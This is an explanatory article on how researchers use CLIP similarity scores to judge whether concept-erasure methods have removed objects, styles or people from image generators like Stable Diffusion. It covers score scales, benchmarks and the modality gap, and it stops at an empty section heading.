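# CLIP scores as evidence that an image generator has lost a concept

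## CLIP, image generators and the removal of concepts

Concept erasure alters a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style, character or person. People want it because generators trained on pictures from the web can imitate living artists, reproduce copyrighted characters and private photographs, and draw explicit scenes. Retraining without the offending pictures is rarely practical. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors for training Stable Diffusion v1, an openly released generator used in much erasure research. Erasure methods change the finished model instead, and the one in Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues' *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) takes about five minutes per concept.

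The concept to be removed is called the target concept. Many methods also need an anchor concept, which the altered model should draw instead. To remove Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, Kumari and colleagues used plain "cat" as the anchor.

After removing a concept from an image generator, researchers have to check that it is gone. Looking through hundreds of images per concept is slow, so many use CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that compares images with text. If the new images get a low CLIP score for the words "Grumpy Cat", these researchers count the cat as erased. Whether a low score shows that the cat is absent depends on what CLIP computes. It also matters that the generator already contains part of CLIP.

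### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with their captions. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the collection used 500,000 search queries, made up of common words, word pairs and names, with up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The captions were the only supervision.

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. In the version called ViT-B/32, the image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and passes them through a 12-layer transformer. The text encoder uses a separate 12-layer transformer, and each encoder outputs 512 numbers. Version names like this one appear throughout the literature on concept erasure. The last number is the width of a patch in pixels, so ViT-L/14,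 which is a larger model, uses a finer grid.

Training is contrastive, meaning that CLIP gets its signal from comparing right pairs with wrong ones. Take a batch of N images and their N captions. The encoders produce image vectors v₁ to v_N and text vectors c₁ to c_N, and every image can then be compared with every caption by cosine similarity:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For image i, the loss is

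−log [ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)) ]

The fraction is the correct caption's share of the total over all captions in the batch, and the loss shrinks as that share approaches one. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training averages the two terms. CLIP learns the factor s, called the logit scale, along with its other weights. It is about 100 in OpenAI's released models.

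Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch does not change this loss, because the amount cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Training rewards CLIP for scoring the right caption above the wrong ones, but it does not fix the value of any single cosine, so a cosine of zero has no special meaning.

### The CLIP score and its scales

The CLIP score is the cosine between the vectors of an image and a text. Hessel and colleagues proposed it for grading how well a caption describes a photograph. It agreed with human ratings better than older metrics that compared the caption with human-written ones. People who study image generators instead hold the text fixed and use the score to grade the image.

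Several versions of the score are in use. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from roughly zero to 0.4, none of them negative, and multiplied them by 2.5 to spread the scores over a more readable range of about 0 to 1. A common software implementation, documented in Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, multiplies the cosine by 100. In *GLIDE*, an early text-to-image system, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) multiplied the cosine by the logit scale, which was also 100, and averaged the results over a batch of images.

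| Version | Formula | CLIP model | If the cosine is 0.20 | If the cosine is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | cos(v, c) | any | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 times the positive part | 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0) | ViT-B/32 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 100 times the positive part | max(100 × cos(v, c), 0) | ViT-L/14 by default | 20 | 30 |
| Logit-scaled mean | average of s × cos(v, c), s = 100 | ViT-B/16 | 20 | 30 |

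Rescaling doesn't change the order of images, so the choice of scale doesn't matter within one study. Comparing scores between studies can mislead, because the differently scaled versions share a name. In *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, a paper on choosing between generators, Hu, Leung and Farnia (2025) give the formula with a multiplier of 100 and credit it to Hessel and colleagues. They report a score of 36.10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts that contain the word "car", which would be 0.90 on the scale that Hessel and colleagues defined.

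Undoing the multiplication does not make scores fully comparable, because different CLIP models produce different spreads of cosines. Hessel and colleagues warned that their factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32. According to *CLIP Score*, a documentation page for the erasure-testing library eval-learn, scores are comparable only when the same CLIP model produced them. Reports should therefore give both the formula and the scorer, meaning the CLIP model used, with each score. The wording of the text also has an effect. Hessel and colleagues got slightly better agreement with people when they put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption.

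The absolute value of a CLIP score is weak evidence of what an image shows. In an example from Lightning AI's documentation, ViT-B/16 scores a square of random coloured pixels at 24.4 out of 100 against "a photo of a cat". According to eval-learn, images from Stable Diffusion typically score between 20 and 35 against the prompts that produced them. The two figures may come from different scorers, so they are not exactly comparable, but a score in the low twenties need not mean that a faint trace of cat remains. Scores between an image and a text fall in a low and rather narrow range, and even a perfect match comes nowhere near 100. Comparisons within one medium can score much higher. In Lightning AI's examples, two different squares of random pixels score 99.5 against each other, and two sentences reporting the same news story score 91.4.

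### Zero-shot classification

Because a single score is hard to read, researchers often compare several. In zero-shot CLIP classification they write one candidate text for each possible label, compute the cosine of the image with every text, and choose the label with the highest. "Zero-shot" means that CLIP gets no extra training on those labels. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities:

p(label k | image) = exp(s · cos(v, cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(v, cⱼ))

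CLIP classifies an image by applying the softmax from its training loss to a list of labels instead of a batch of captions. The logit scale does not affect which label ranks first, but it turns small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. With a scale of 100 and two candidate labels, a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity gives the top label a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 0.03 gives it 95 percent. CLIP can therefore assign "cat" a probability of 95 percent when the image's cosine similarity is 0.27 with "cat" and 0.24 with the other label.

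The probabilities also add up to one across the researcher's list of labels. The list has no "none of these" option unless someone adds it, so even the square of random pixels would get a label. For erasure, the shortest useful list has two entries, the target and the anchor, and Kumari and colleagues used a test of this kind.

Candidate texts usually put the label into a template such as "a photo of a ...". For an artist, the template might be "a painting in the style of ...". CLIP was trained on captions, most of which are phrases or sentences, so a label in a template resembles its training data more than a bare noun does. The template can also resolve ambiguity, since "a photo of a crane, a type of bird" rules out the construction machine. Similar phrases serve as prompts for the generator, which can cause confusion because "a photo of a dog" may be the prompt that produced an image,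 the text CLIP scores it against, or both.

### Where CLIP sits in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, and an image decoder then converts the result into pixels in a single pass. The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, because this keeps the computation manageable. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each.

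To train the denoising network, a U-Net, the developers add a known amount of noise ε to the latent of a real picture and have the network predict it. The loss is the squared error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t and τ(y) is the encoded prompt. When the model generates, it makes this prediction twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and then exaggerates the difference between them. That trick, classifier-free guidance, pulls the image harder towards the words.

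The prompt gets into the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each of these holds three matrices. One turns the image features at each position into queries Q, and the other two turn the text vectors into keys K and values V. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the keys. In effect, every position in the picture receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query fits the key of each piece of the prompt. The key and value matrices are the place where words acquire their visual consequences, and many erasure methods go straight for them.

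Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 1.x instead uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, with its weights kept fixed. The U-Net receives the encoder's full output, one vector for each token of the prompt, whereas the CLIP score uses a single vector for the whole text. CLIP's image encoder is not used to generate the image.

The generator and the scorer therefore share a text network. ViT-L/14 is also the default scorer in Lightning AI's software, so by default the words "Grumpy Cat" pass through the same network twice, first to steer the generator and then to grade its output. Using a different scorer reduces this overlap but does not remove it. OpenCLIP is the best-known version of CLIP that other groups have retrained on other data, but according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), the two billion pairs in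 LAION-2B, a dataset used to train OpenCLIP, were first filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Stable Diffusion v1 was trained on subsets of the same collection.

### Which parts erasure methods change

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, sorted the methods published up to then by how they make the change and by which component they touch. A common recipe is to make the altered network treat the target as the original network treated the anchor. In symbols, the method minimises

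‖Φ_new(z_t, target) − Φ_old(z_t, anchor)‖²

where Φ is the noise prediction for a noisy latent and a text. Kumari and colleagues followed a version of this. They had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them, and swapped "Grumpy Cat" into the prompts. Then they adjusted the weights until the network predicted the same noise for both wordings.

The narrowest edits to the U-Net change only the key and value matrices in its cross-attention layers, so that the target's name produces the keys and values that the anchor's name used to produce. Some methods do this by gradual fine-tuning. Others, such as Unified Concept Editing, choose the new matrix W that minimises ‖W · c_target − W_old · c_anchor‖² plus terms that preserve other concepts. Because W is the only unknown, it can be calculated directly, without a training loop.

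Fine-tuning can also change all the weights of the U-Net, the denoising network, or only the most influential ones. Kumari and colleagues compared fine-tuning the U-Net with changing only its cross-attention weights or only the embedding of the target's name. Changing only the embedding erased characters about as well as the other methods, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring them back. Full fine-tuning worked best against memorised training images. Across eight prompts, it reduced the average share of near-copies from 60.1 to 0.3 percent, as measured by a copy-detection model rather than CLIP.

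An adapter is a small trainable module added alongside the original weights. SPM, one of the methods in the survey, uses one-dimensional adapters that can be transferred from one diffusion model to another. MACE combines adapters with direct edits to cross-attention and can remove up to 100 concepts.

Some methods leave the U-Net unchanged and modify the text encoder that processes the prompt. ReFACT makes a small edit to the weights of CLIP's text encoder, while Safe-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP on matched safe and unsafe examples. An advantage of this approach is that the edited encoder can be used in any generator built around the same CLIP model. However, it complicates evaluation because the method changes the same kind of network that computes the CLIP score.

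Kim and Qi also include interventions that don't change the model's weights. Some adjust the guidance during generation, and others rewrite the prompt or its vectors. Anyone who has the model files can skip these steps.

Nearly all of these methods change how the model turns a prompt into an image, and blocking a concept for one prompt does not guarantee that it is blocked for others. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, their model still produced *The Starry Night* when prompted with the painting's title. A CLIP score covers only the images the tester generated, so it does not show whether other prompts would still produce the concept.

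### A low score for the target, a high score for everything else

Erasure studies use the CLIP score in two ways. On prompts for the target, researchers compare the images with the target's name and read a low score as success. On unrelated prompts, they compare each image with its own prompt, and a high score means that the model has kept its general ability. Kumari and colleagues did both in one paper, looking for low scores on Grumpy Cat and high scores on other breeds of cat.

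Kim and Qi list the CLIP score only as a measure of how well a model still follows general prompts, typically captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. To test erasure, they describe using a classifier to detect whether the target still appears, though zero-shot CLIP can serve as that classifier. According to eval-learn's documentation, a model that still produces nudity can do well on general prompts, so a high score on them is not evidence of erasure. That evidence has to come from images generated from prompts for the target. If CLIP is used to assess those images, a low score supports the claim that the concept is gone.

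Checking for high CLIP scores on other concepts is still useful, because it can reveal when a low score on the target comes from wider damage to the model. As a baseline, Kumari and colleagues trained a model to increase its error on images of the target. With longer training, the model began to produce noise, and its images of related characters also got worse, including those of BB-8 when the target was R2-D2, another *Star Wars* robot. A tester who scored only the R2-D2 prompts could have mistaken this damage for successful erasure.

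## How published erasure studies use CLIP

### The Grumpy Cat test

Kumari and colleagues tested their method in a way that many later studies share. They generated 200 images from ten prompts for each target concept, and as many for its anchor and for related concepts the model should keep. They relied mainly on two CLIP measures to decide whether the target was gone.

One was the CLIP score against the target's name. The other, which they called CLIP accuracy, was the two-way choice between target and anchor. It gives the share of images that CLIP places closer to "Grumpy Cat" than to "cat". If t and a are the text vectors for target and anchor, scaled to length one, an image with vector v counts as Grumpy Cat when

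v · (t − a) > 0

Lower values of both measures mean more successful erasure, and the reverse holds for related concepts.

The score for an erased Grumpy Cat is hard to interpret alone because the anchor is also a cat. A side experiment compared two sources of training prompts for erasing Grumpy Cat. The score against "Grumpy Cat" was 0.651 with one and 0.639 with the other, while related concepts scored 0.801 and 0.796. These values are too high to be plain cosines. If they are cosines multiplied by 2.5, the cosines are about 0.26 for the erased cat and 0.32 for the related concepts. Stable Diffusion's images normally reach a range against their own prompts that easily includes 0.26, so the score of a successfully erased Grumpy Cat is low only compared with other scores.

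CLIP accuracy partly addresses this problem by comparing an image's cosine similarity to "Grumpy Cat" with its similarity to "cat". Fur, whiskers and ears raise both similarities, so they largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other, leaving whatever separates the two texts in CLIP's vectors. However, every image is still assigned to one of the two texts, even if it matches neither.

Kumari and colleagues used the same pair of measures for artists, with texts such as "Van Gogh style", and for prompts with small spelling mistakes. They also tried to remove a combination of concepts, "kids with guns", while keeping children and guns as separate subjects. After the change, images from "kids with guns" prompts scored 0.62 against "kids", almost the same as the baseline model's 0.63, but their score against "guns" fell from 0.60 to 0.52. They concluded that the combination was gone. They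 put the standard error below 0.005 for all their CLIP scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But the average could have fallen because guns vanished from some images or because they became less distinct in all of them. The paper's sample images show children without guns, which supports the first explanation.

Besides using CLIP scores, the researchers printed many sample images and used KID, a statistic that compares two sets of pictures, to measure how far the new images of the target had moved from the original model's images. They also used CLIP to build training data for erasing a style, by searching for prompts whose CLIP vectors lay close to that of the word "painting". For artists, then, CLIP helped to choose the training prompts, encoded the text inside Stable Diffusion and scored the results.

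### What twenty studies measured

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) lists the measures used in 20 erasure studies, including one of their own. Seventeen of the 20 report a CLIP score for some purpose. The table shows how many studies used each of the more common measures, and a study that used several is counted in each of those rows.

| What the measure is meant to show | Measure | Studies |
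|---|---|---|
| The target is gone | CLIP similarity between a text and the altered model's images | 8 |
| | CLIP accuracy, the choice between erased and not erased | 2 |
| | CLIP error rate, another two-way choice | 1 |
| | Accuracy of a pretrained image classifier | 7 |
| | Share of images where the target is missing from a classifier's top guesses | 3 |
| Other concepts are intact | CLIP score on COCO captions | 6 |
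| | CLIP score using the original model's images | 5 |
| | FID on COCO captions | 8 |

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and ignores the prompts.

Plain CLIP similarity was the most common single measure of erasure in these studies, just ahead of image classifiers. The rows cannot be added up to get the number of studies that relied on CLIP, because some studies appear in more than one row. Kumari and colleagues, for instance, reported both a score and an accuracy. The list also does not show how much weight each study put on each measure. A paper that reports a falling CLIP score along with a classifier's result and a page of sample images makes a stronger case than one that reports the score alone, but each would add one to the count of eight.

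Results from different papers are hard to compare because the measures differ so much. Fuchi and Takagi therefore built a common test, EraseEval, and ran 11 published methods through it. They erased 18 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: six objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and four celebrities.

### Near-perfect scores on unrelated prompts

EraseEval uses the CLIP score only on unrelated prompts. Fuchi and Takagi took 1,000 captions from COCO and divided the altered model's average CLIP score by the original model's, with any result above one counted as one:

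M₃ = min( CS(altered) / CS(original), 1 )

Ten of the 11 methods averaged between 0.964 and 1.000 in every category of concept. The original model scored 0.279, so even the lowest of these averages corresponds to a loss of only about 0.01 in cosine similarity. Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the CLIP score, used this way, does not effectively separate the methods.

The same methods differed widely on a direct test of the target. Fuchi and Takagi gave the original and altered models the same prompt naming the erased concept. GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal language model, described both images, and a text encoder measured how similar the two descriptions were. If GPT-4o and a separate detection model both found the target in the altered model's image, the image scored zero. A high score means that the target is gone and the rest of the picture is largely preserved.

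| Method | CLIP score kept on unrelated prompts | Direct test of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 1.000 | 0.501 |
| ESD | 0.991 | 0.485 |
| MACE | 0.995 | 0.624 |
| UCE | 0.993 | 0.835 |
| Receler | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| SDD | 0.365 | 0.937 |

These are averages over the six objects. Ablating Concepts is the method of Kumari and colleagues, UCE is Unified Concept Editing, and ESD, a widely used method, fine-tunes the model to steer away from the target. Ablating Concepts had the best possible value in the CLIP column, and Receler had the lowest of the ten methods that kept their scores. On the direct test, Receler was the best of all 11 and Ablating Concepts was near the bottom. Most of the difference came from common animals. In Fuchi and Takagi's reimplementation, Ablating Concepts scored zero for "cat" and "frog", meaning both checks still detected the animal in every image,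 but about 0.97 for a tench (a freshwater fish), a gas pump and a golf ball.

The near-perfect CLIP scores may well be accurate, since most methods aim to leave unrelated prompts alone and a successful one should score close to one. But when ten methods all score well, the scores barely help a reader choose between them. The CLIP scores were informative about SDD, a fine-tuning method whose score on unrelated prompts fell to about a third of the original. SDD did well on the direct test, so someone who looked only at that test could have chosen a badly damaged model.

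### Averages, maxima and longer lists

Researchers who use CLIP to show that a target is gone calculate their results from the cosines in several ways. To compare these methods, suppose the original model draws Grumpy Cat in all ten images, each with a cosine of 0.32 against "Grumpy Cat" and 0.28 against "cat". After erasure, nine images show ordinary cats, each with a cosine of 0.25 against "Grumpy Cat" and 0.27 against "cat". The tenth still shows Grumpy Cat, with the same cosines as before.

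| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score against "Grumpy Cat" | 0.32 | 0.257 |
| Maximum score against "Grumpy Cat" | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Share closer to "Grumpy Cat" than to "cat" | 100% | 10% |
| Share with "Grumpy Cat" first among 200 names | 100% | 10% |

The last row assumes that no other name on the list scores higher than these two.

The mean falls by 0.063, as it would if all ten images had become slightly less like Grumpy Cat. The maximum does not change, because one image still shows the target. If CLIP ranks the two names correctly, the two-way choice gives the share of failures, which is closer to what most people want to know.

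Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, had a good reason to prefer the maximum. They wanted to know whether any input could bring the concept back. Their method fine-tunes the model to draw the target, records how the weights changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original weights. To test the result, they first searched for 100 artificial word vectors that make the original model draw the target. The search kept these vectors different from one another and spread them over five ranges of similarity to the concept's name. Pham and colleagues then generated one image from each vector and one from the name itself. Their "Erasure Score" is the highest CLIP similarity between any of these images and the name:

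ES = maxᵢ cos(vᵢ, c_target)

The Erasure Score is a maximum, so a low score means that every image scored low, which is a stronger result than a low mean. The score also helped the researchers decide how much of the weight change to subtract. However, if CLIP gives one harmless picture a high score by mistake, the method appears to have failed, and such a mistake becomes more likely as the number of images grows. Erasure Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of images, and preferably the same word vectors.

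Another option is to subtract the altered model's score from the original model's. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, did this to find out which other concepts suffer when a model loses its target. For each concept they generated 200 images from both models, starting from the same random noise, and averaged the differences:

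δ(c) = (1/200) Σᵢ [ S(original image i, c) − S(altered image i, c) ]

Some names get higher CLIP scores than others whatever the picture shows, and subtracting two scores for the same text removes this effect. Bui and colleagues found that erasing "nudity" had a large effect on "person" and "women" but very little on "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" mostly affected "boat", "car" and "bus". The same subtraction could measure the loss of the erased concept, and Kumari and colleagues did something close to this with "kids with guns".

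The choice of text matters as much as the way of averaging. Many studies compare images with the target's name, but others use the whole prompt. To test the erasure of artists' styles, Bui and colleagues wrote long prompts specific to each artist and scored each image against its own prompt. Their method averaged 21.57 on the erased artists, compared with 23.56 for ESD, and both methods stayed near 30 on the retained artists. A whole prompt describes a scene as well as a style, so a lower score can mean that the artist's style has gone, that the model no longer draws the scene correctly, or some of each. The scores on the retained artists make general damage less likely, but they do not show what changed in the images for the erased artists.

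Scoring an image against only the harmless part of the prompt avoids mixing the erased concept with the rest of the request. Fuchi and Takagi mention one such measure, the in-prompt CLIP score from Six-CD, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues released in 2024. For a prompt like "Grumpy Cat asleep on a red sofa", the comparison text would keep the red sofa and drop the cat. A high score then means that the model still carries out the rest of the request. The measure needs a separate test for the cat, because an image of the sofa can score just as well with Grumpy Cat on it as without.

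### Practice in 2026

Some recent papers still use CLIP to decide whether a concept is present. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, studied what happens when a model has to lose 100 concepts one after another. They introduced a method called CEASE and compared it with seven earlier ones on celebrities, artists' styles, and individual objects and characters, which they call instances. For every task they reported the average CLIP score between images and prompts. They added a recognition test for two of the tasks:

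- For instances, CLIP chose the best match for each image from 200 names, 100 erased and 100 retained.
- For celebrities, they asked Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, to name the person.

The results for the erased concepts show how much depends on the choice of measure.

| Task | Model | Average CLIP score | Recognised as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Original | 30.95 | 88.0% |
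| | ESD | 21.64 | 23.0% |
| | CEASE | 21.54 | 3.5% |
| Instances | Original | 28.02 | 80.2% |
| | ESD | 20.08 | 28.9% |
| | CEASE | 21.08 | 11.8% |

For celebrities, ESD and CEASE have almost the same CLIP score, yet Qwen2-VL recognised the erased person more than six times as often in ESD's images as in CEASE's. In the instance category, ESD has the lower average CLIP score, which normally counts as stronger erasure, but CLIP picked the erased concept out of 200 names more than twice as often for ESD's images as for CEASE's.

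General damage probably explains the disagreement. ESD's average score on the retained instances fell from 28.46 to 20.22, so its images matched prompts less well whether or not the concept was a target. An image can lose similarity to every name on the list and still be closest to the right one. CEASE's score on the retained instances stayed at 27.15, which suggests that its lower score on the targets reflects a more selective change. Ranking these methods only by their average score on erased instances would reverse the order given by CLIP's classification.

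Wu and colleagues had no recognition test for styles. CEASE lowered the CLIP score on erased artists from 28.31 to 23.43, while an automatic rating of the pictures' attractiveness barely changed (5.91 compared with 6.01). Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the model now drew coherent paintings in other styles. The rating makes it unlikely that the images had turned to noise, but the claim that the artist's style is gone depends on the CLIP score and two measures of how much the images changed, none of which identifies a style.

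In *TILDE*, CLIP decides what counts as the concept during training. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, write several short descriptions of the target, such as "a photo of Pikachu" and "Pikachu, the yellow Pokemon character", and average an image's cosine similarity with all of them. If the average s stays below a threshold τ, there is no penalty. Above it, the penalty is

E = λ · ( exp(α(s − τ)) − 1 )

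where λ sets the size of the penalty and α sets how steeply it rises. Training makes images less likely the larger their penalty, and otherwise tries to keep the original model's behaviour. The threshold protects images that resemble Pikachu only a little, such as other yellow cartoon animals, from being pushed away as well. The design gives CLIP a great deal of responsibility. If it misses a Pikachu, the image receives no penalty and the model has no reason to stop drawing it. A low score from the same CLIP model after training would mainly confirm that the training had done what it was set up to do, so evidence of erasure would have to come from somewhere else.

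Other papers from 2026 use tools other than CLIP to test whether a concept is present. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, define the erasure rate as the share of images in which a concept detector does not find the target. They use the CLIP score to measure how well an image matches its prompt, and a higher score is better. They also use it when they attack an altered model to bring a concept back. An attack can fool the detector with an image that does not really show the concept, so they also require the image to match the target prompt. A low CLIP score therefore casts doubt on an attack even when the detector finds the concept.

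*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether erased concepts return when users fine-tune the model for their own purposes. In its results for "gun", a high CLIP score is again a good sign, and separate measures track the return of guns. Readers comparing these papers have to check whether a high or low CLIP score indicates success in each one.

### Why researchers keep using CLIP

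The main argument for CLIP is that researchers can use it for any concept they can name in text. A standard object classifier can recognise a golf ball or a church, but it has no category for Grumpy Cat or the style of a living illustrator. Bui and colleagues pointed out that generators can draw too many things for anyone to train a classifier to detect them all. They therefore called CLIP the most suitable existing metric for measuring whether an image includes a concept, but added that the field still lacked a comprehensive one.

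Their own experiments follow this reasoning. They used CLIP for styles, for which they had no ready-made detector. For objects, they chose ten ImageNet classes and used ResNet-50, a classifier trained on such classes. For nudity, they ran a detector for exposed body parts on 4,703 images because they expected CLIP to be less reliable for sexual content.

Cost is another argument for CLIP, which is small by current standards and can score thousands of images on a researcher's own computer. Fuchi and Takagi paid about $30 to use GPT-4o in their evaluation, and the cost led them to limit the direct test to five images per prompt, although they thought that up to 100 would have made it more reliable. GPT-4o also did not describe some of the concepts as instructed, and they noted that safety training and moderation can stop such models from giving the expected answers. This is a problem for erasure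 studies, which often try to remove celebrities and explicit scenes. CLIP has no such restrictions because it only returns a number.

Researchers also use CLIP scores to compare new methods with old ones, since most earlier papers report them, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. Pham and colleagues scored images with a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, while Bui and colleagues used Lightning AI's software, so scores from the two papers are hard to compare. Bui and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both solved this problem by rerunning the earlier methods and scoring all the images in the same way. This approach would allow a fair comparison with any other measure too.

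The alternatives to CLIP also make mistakes. When Bui and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on images from the unaltered model, its top guess was not the requested object for 22 percent of them. Either the generator had failed to draw the object or the classifier had failed to recognise it, and the percentage doesn't show how often each happened. An erasure rate of 98 percent therefore has to be compared with a baseline of 22 percent.

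CLIP needs the same kind of baseline for each new name, because it accepts any text but may not recognise what the text describes. Wu and colleagues provide one for their instances. When choosing among 200 names, CLIP correctly identified 80.2 percent of the images that the unaltered model drew of the concepts they planned to erase. The other 19.8 percent would have counted as erased before anyone changed the model.

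## What can be inferred from a low score

Whether a CLIP score of 0.15 points to a missing concept depends on the scores the same scorer gives to images that show the concept and images that don't, rather than on how far 0.15 is below the maximum of 1.

### Matching and unrelated pairs

Images that match a text usually score only about 0.3, although people can optimise an artificial image to score above any real match. Unrelated images and texts also score well above zero, so the gap between matching and unrelated pairs is small.

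Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, traced this to the layout of CLIP's vectors. They ran 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions through CLIP and found that the image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate regions, each a narrow cone. They named the separation the modality gap, a modality being a type of data such as images or text. The average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions. Every vector has length one, and the average image vector was 0.82 away from the average text vector.

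These figures give a rough score for an unrelated pair. Call the average image vector m_I and the average text vector m_T. The average cosine over all combinations of an image and a caption is m_I · m_T, and

‖m_I − m_T‖² = ‖m_I‖² + ‖m_T‖² − 2 (m_I · m_T)

The squared lengths of m_I and m_T are almost equal to the average cosines within each group, so 0.82² ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 (m_I · m_T), and m_I · m_T is about 0.15. This is the average cosine over all 25 million combinations of a photograph and a caption. Nearly all of them pair a photograph with the wrong caption, so 0.15 is roughly the CLIP score for an unrelated picture and text. The estimate assumes that 0.82, 0.47 and 0.51 come from the same version of CLIP.

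Liang and colleagues attributed the gap between image and text vectors partly to initialisation. A network with random weights outputs vectors within a narrow cone, and two separately initialised encoders have different cones. Training then keeps them apart. When the researchers moved the trained image and text vectors closer together, the contrastive loss rose. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04), and the gap grew to 0.75.

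Later work attributes more of the modality gap to the training loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in an idealised experiment without the other suspected causes. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, produced a gap without using text. They gave two identical encoders, with the same starting weights, differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors moved 0.75 apart at a logit scale of 100, which is CLIP's, but stayed within 0.07 of each other at a scale of about 11.

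One explanation is that a high logit scale greatly increases the loss from mistakes. When a wrong caption beats the right one, the loss is roughly the logit scale times the difference between their cosines. At a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.04 gives a loss of about 4. Some mistakes are unavoidable, but training can reduce the loss from them without correcting them. Moving every cosine halfway towards the average shrinks the lead to 0.02 and the loss to about 2. This leaves a narrow range of cosines, with matching pairs far below 1 and unrelated pairs far above 0.

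Switching to another standard scorer does not avoid the problem. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows the same separation in OpenAI's CLIP, in a CLIP model trained on LAION data and in FLAVA, another image-text model. Training with a different loss might make scores easier to interpret, but each concept would still need its own baseline. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a modified loss and got a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the usual loss, while accuracy on ImageNet rose from 51.9 to 54.0 percent.

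### Why no threshold works everywhere

People who assemble training data use fixed thresholds to discard web images whose CLIP score against their own caption is too low. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the cut-off was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. In *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for ways of selecting training data, keeping the top 30 percent of the same pool required a cut-off of 0.281 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 but only 0.243 with its ViT-L/14. A score of 0.26 is therefore in the top 30 percent with ViT-L/14 but not with ViT-B/32.

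These cut-offs also discard 70 percent of the pool, and many of the rejected pictures presumably show what their captions mention. Losing them matters little to someone with billions of pairs to choose from, but in an erasure test, every image that shows the target and scores below the cut-off counts as a success for the erasure method.

A better approach is to build a baseline for the specific test. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards* (2026) provides an example from outside erasure research. The researchers generated four accident pictures from each of 75 injury reports and scored every picture against every report, which gave 300 matching pairs and 22,200 mismatched ones. The mismatched pairs also combine road-accident pictures with road-accident reports, so they show how high CLIP scores are when a picture is of the right general kind but has the wrong details.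 The researchers measured the separation between matching and mismatched scores with Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation.

For erasure, the equivalent is to score images of the target and images of its close relatives against the target's name. In an invented example, images of Grumpy Cat average 0.26, images of other cats average 0.21, and both sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.025. Cohen's d is 2, which is very large by the usual conventions. Yet a cut-off halfway between the means, at 0.235, misses 16 percent of the Grumpy Cats and wrongly flags 16 percent of the other cats.

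What a low score implies then depends on how often the altered model still draws the target:

| Grumpy Cats among 100 images | Grumpy Cats below the cut-off | Other cats below the cut-off | Share of low-scoring images that show Grumpy Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 76 | 2% |
| 50 | 8 | 42 | 16% |
| 90 | 14 | 8 | 63% |

Nearly every low-scoring image lacks the cat if erasure has mostly worked, but most of them still show it if erasure has mostly failed. A low score on a single image is therefore least reliable when the method has performed worst, and the tester does not know in advance how well erasure has worked.

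### The artist's name and the rest of the prompt

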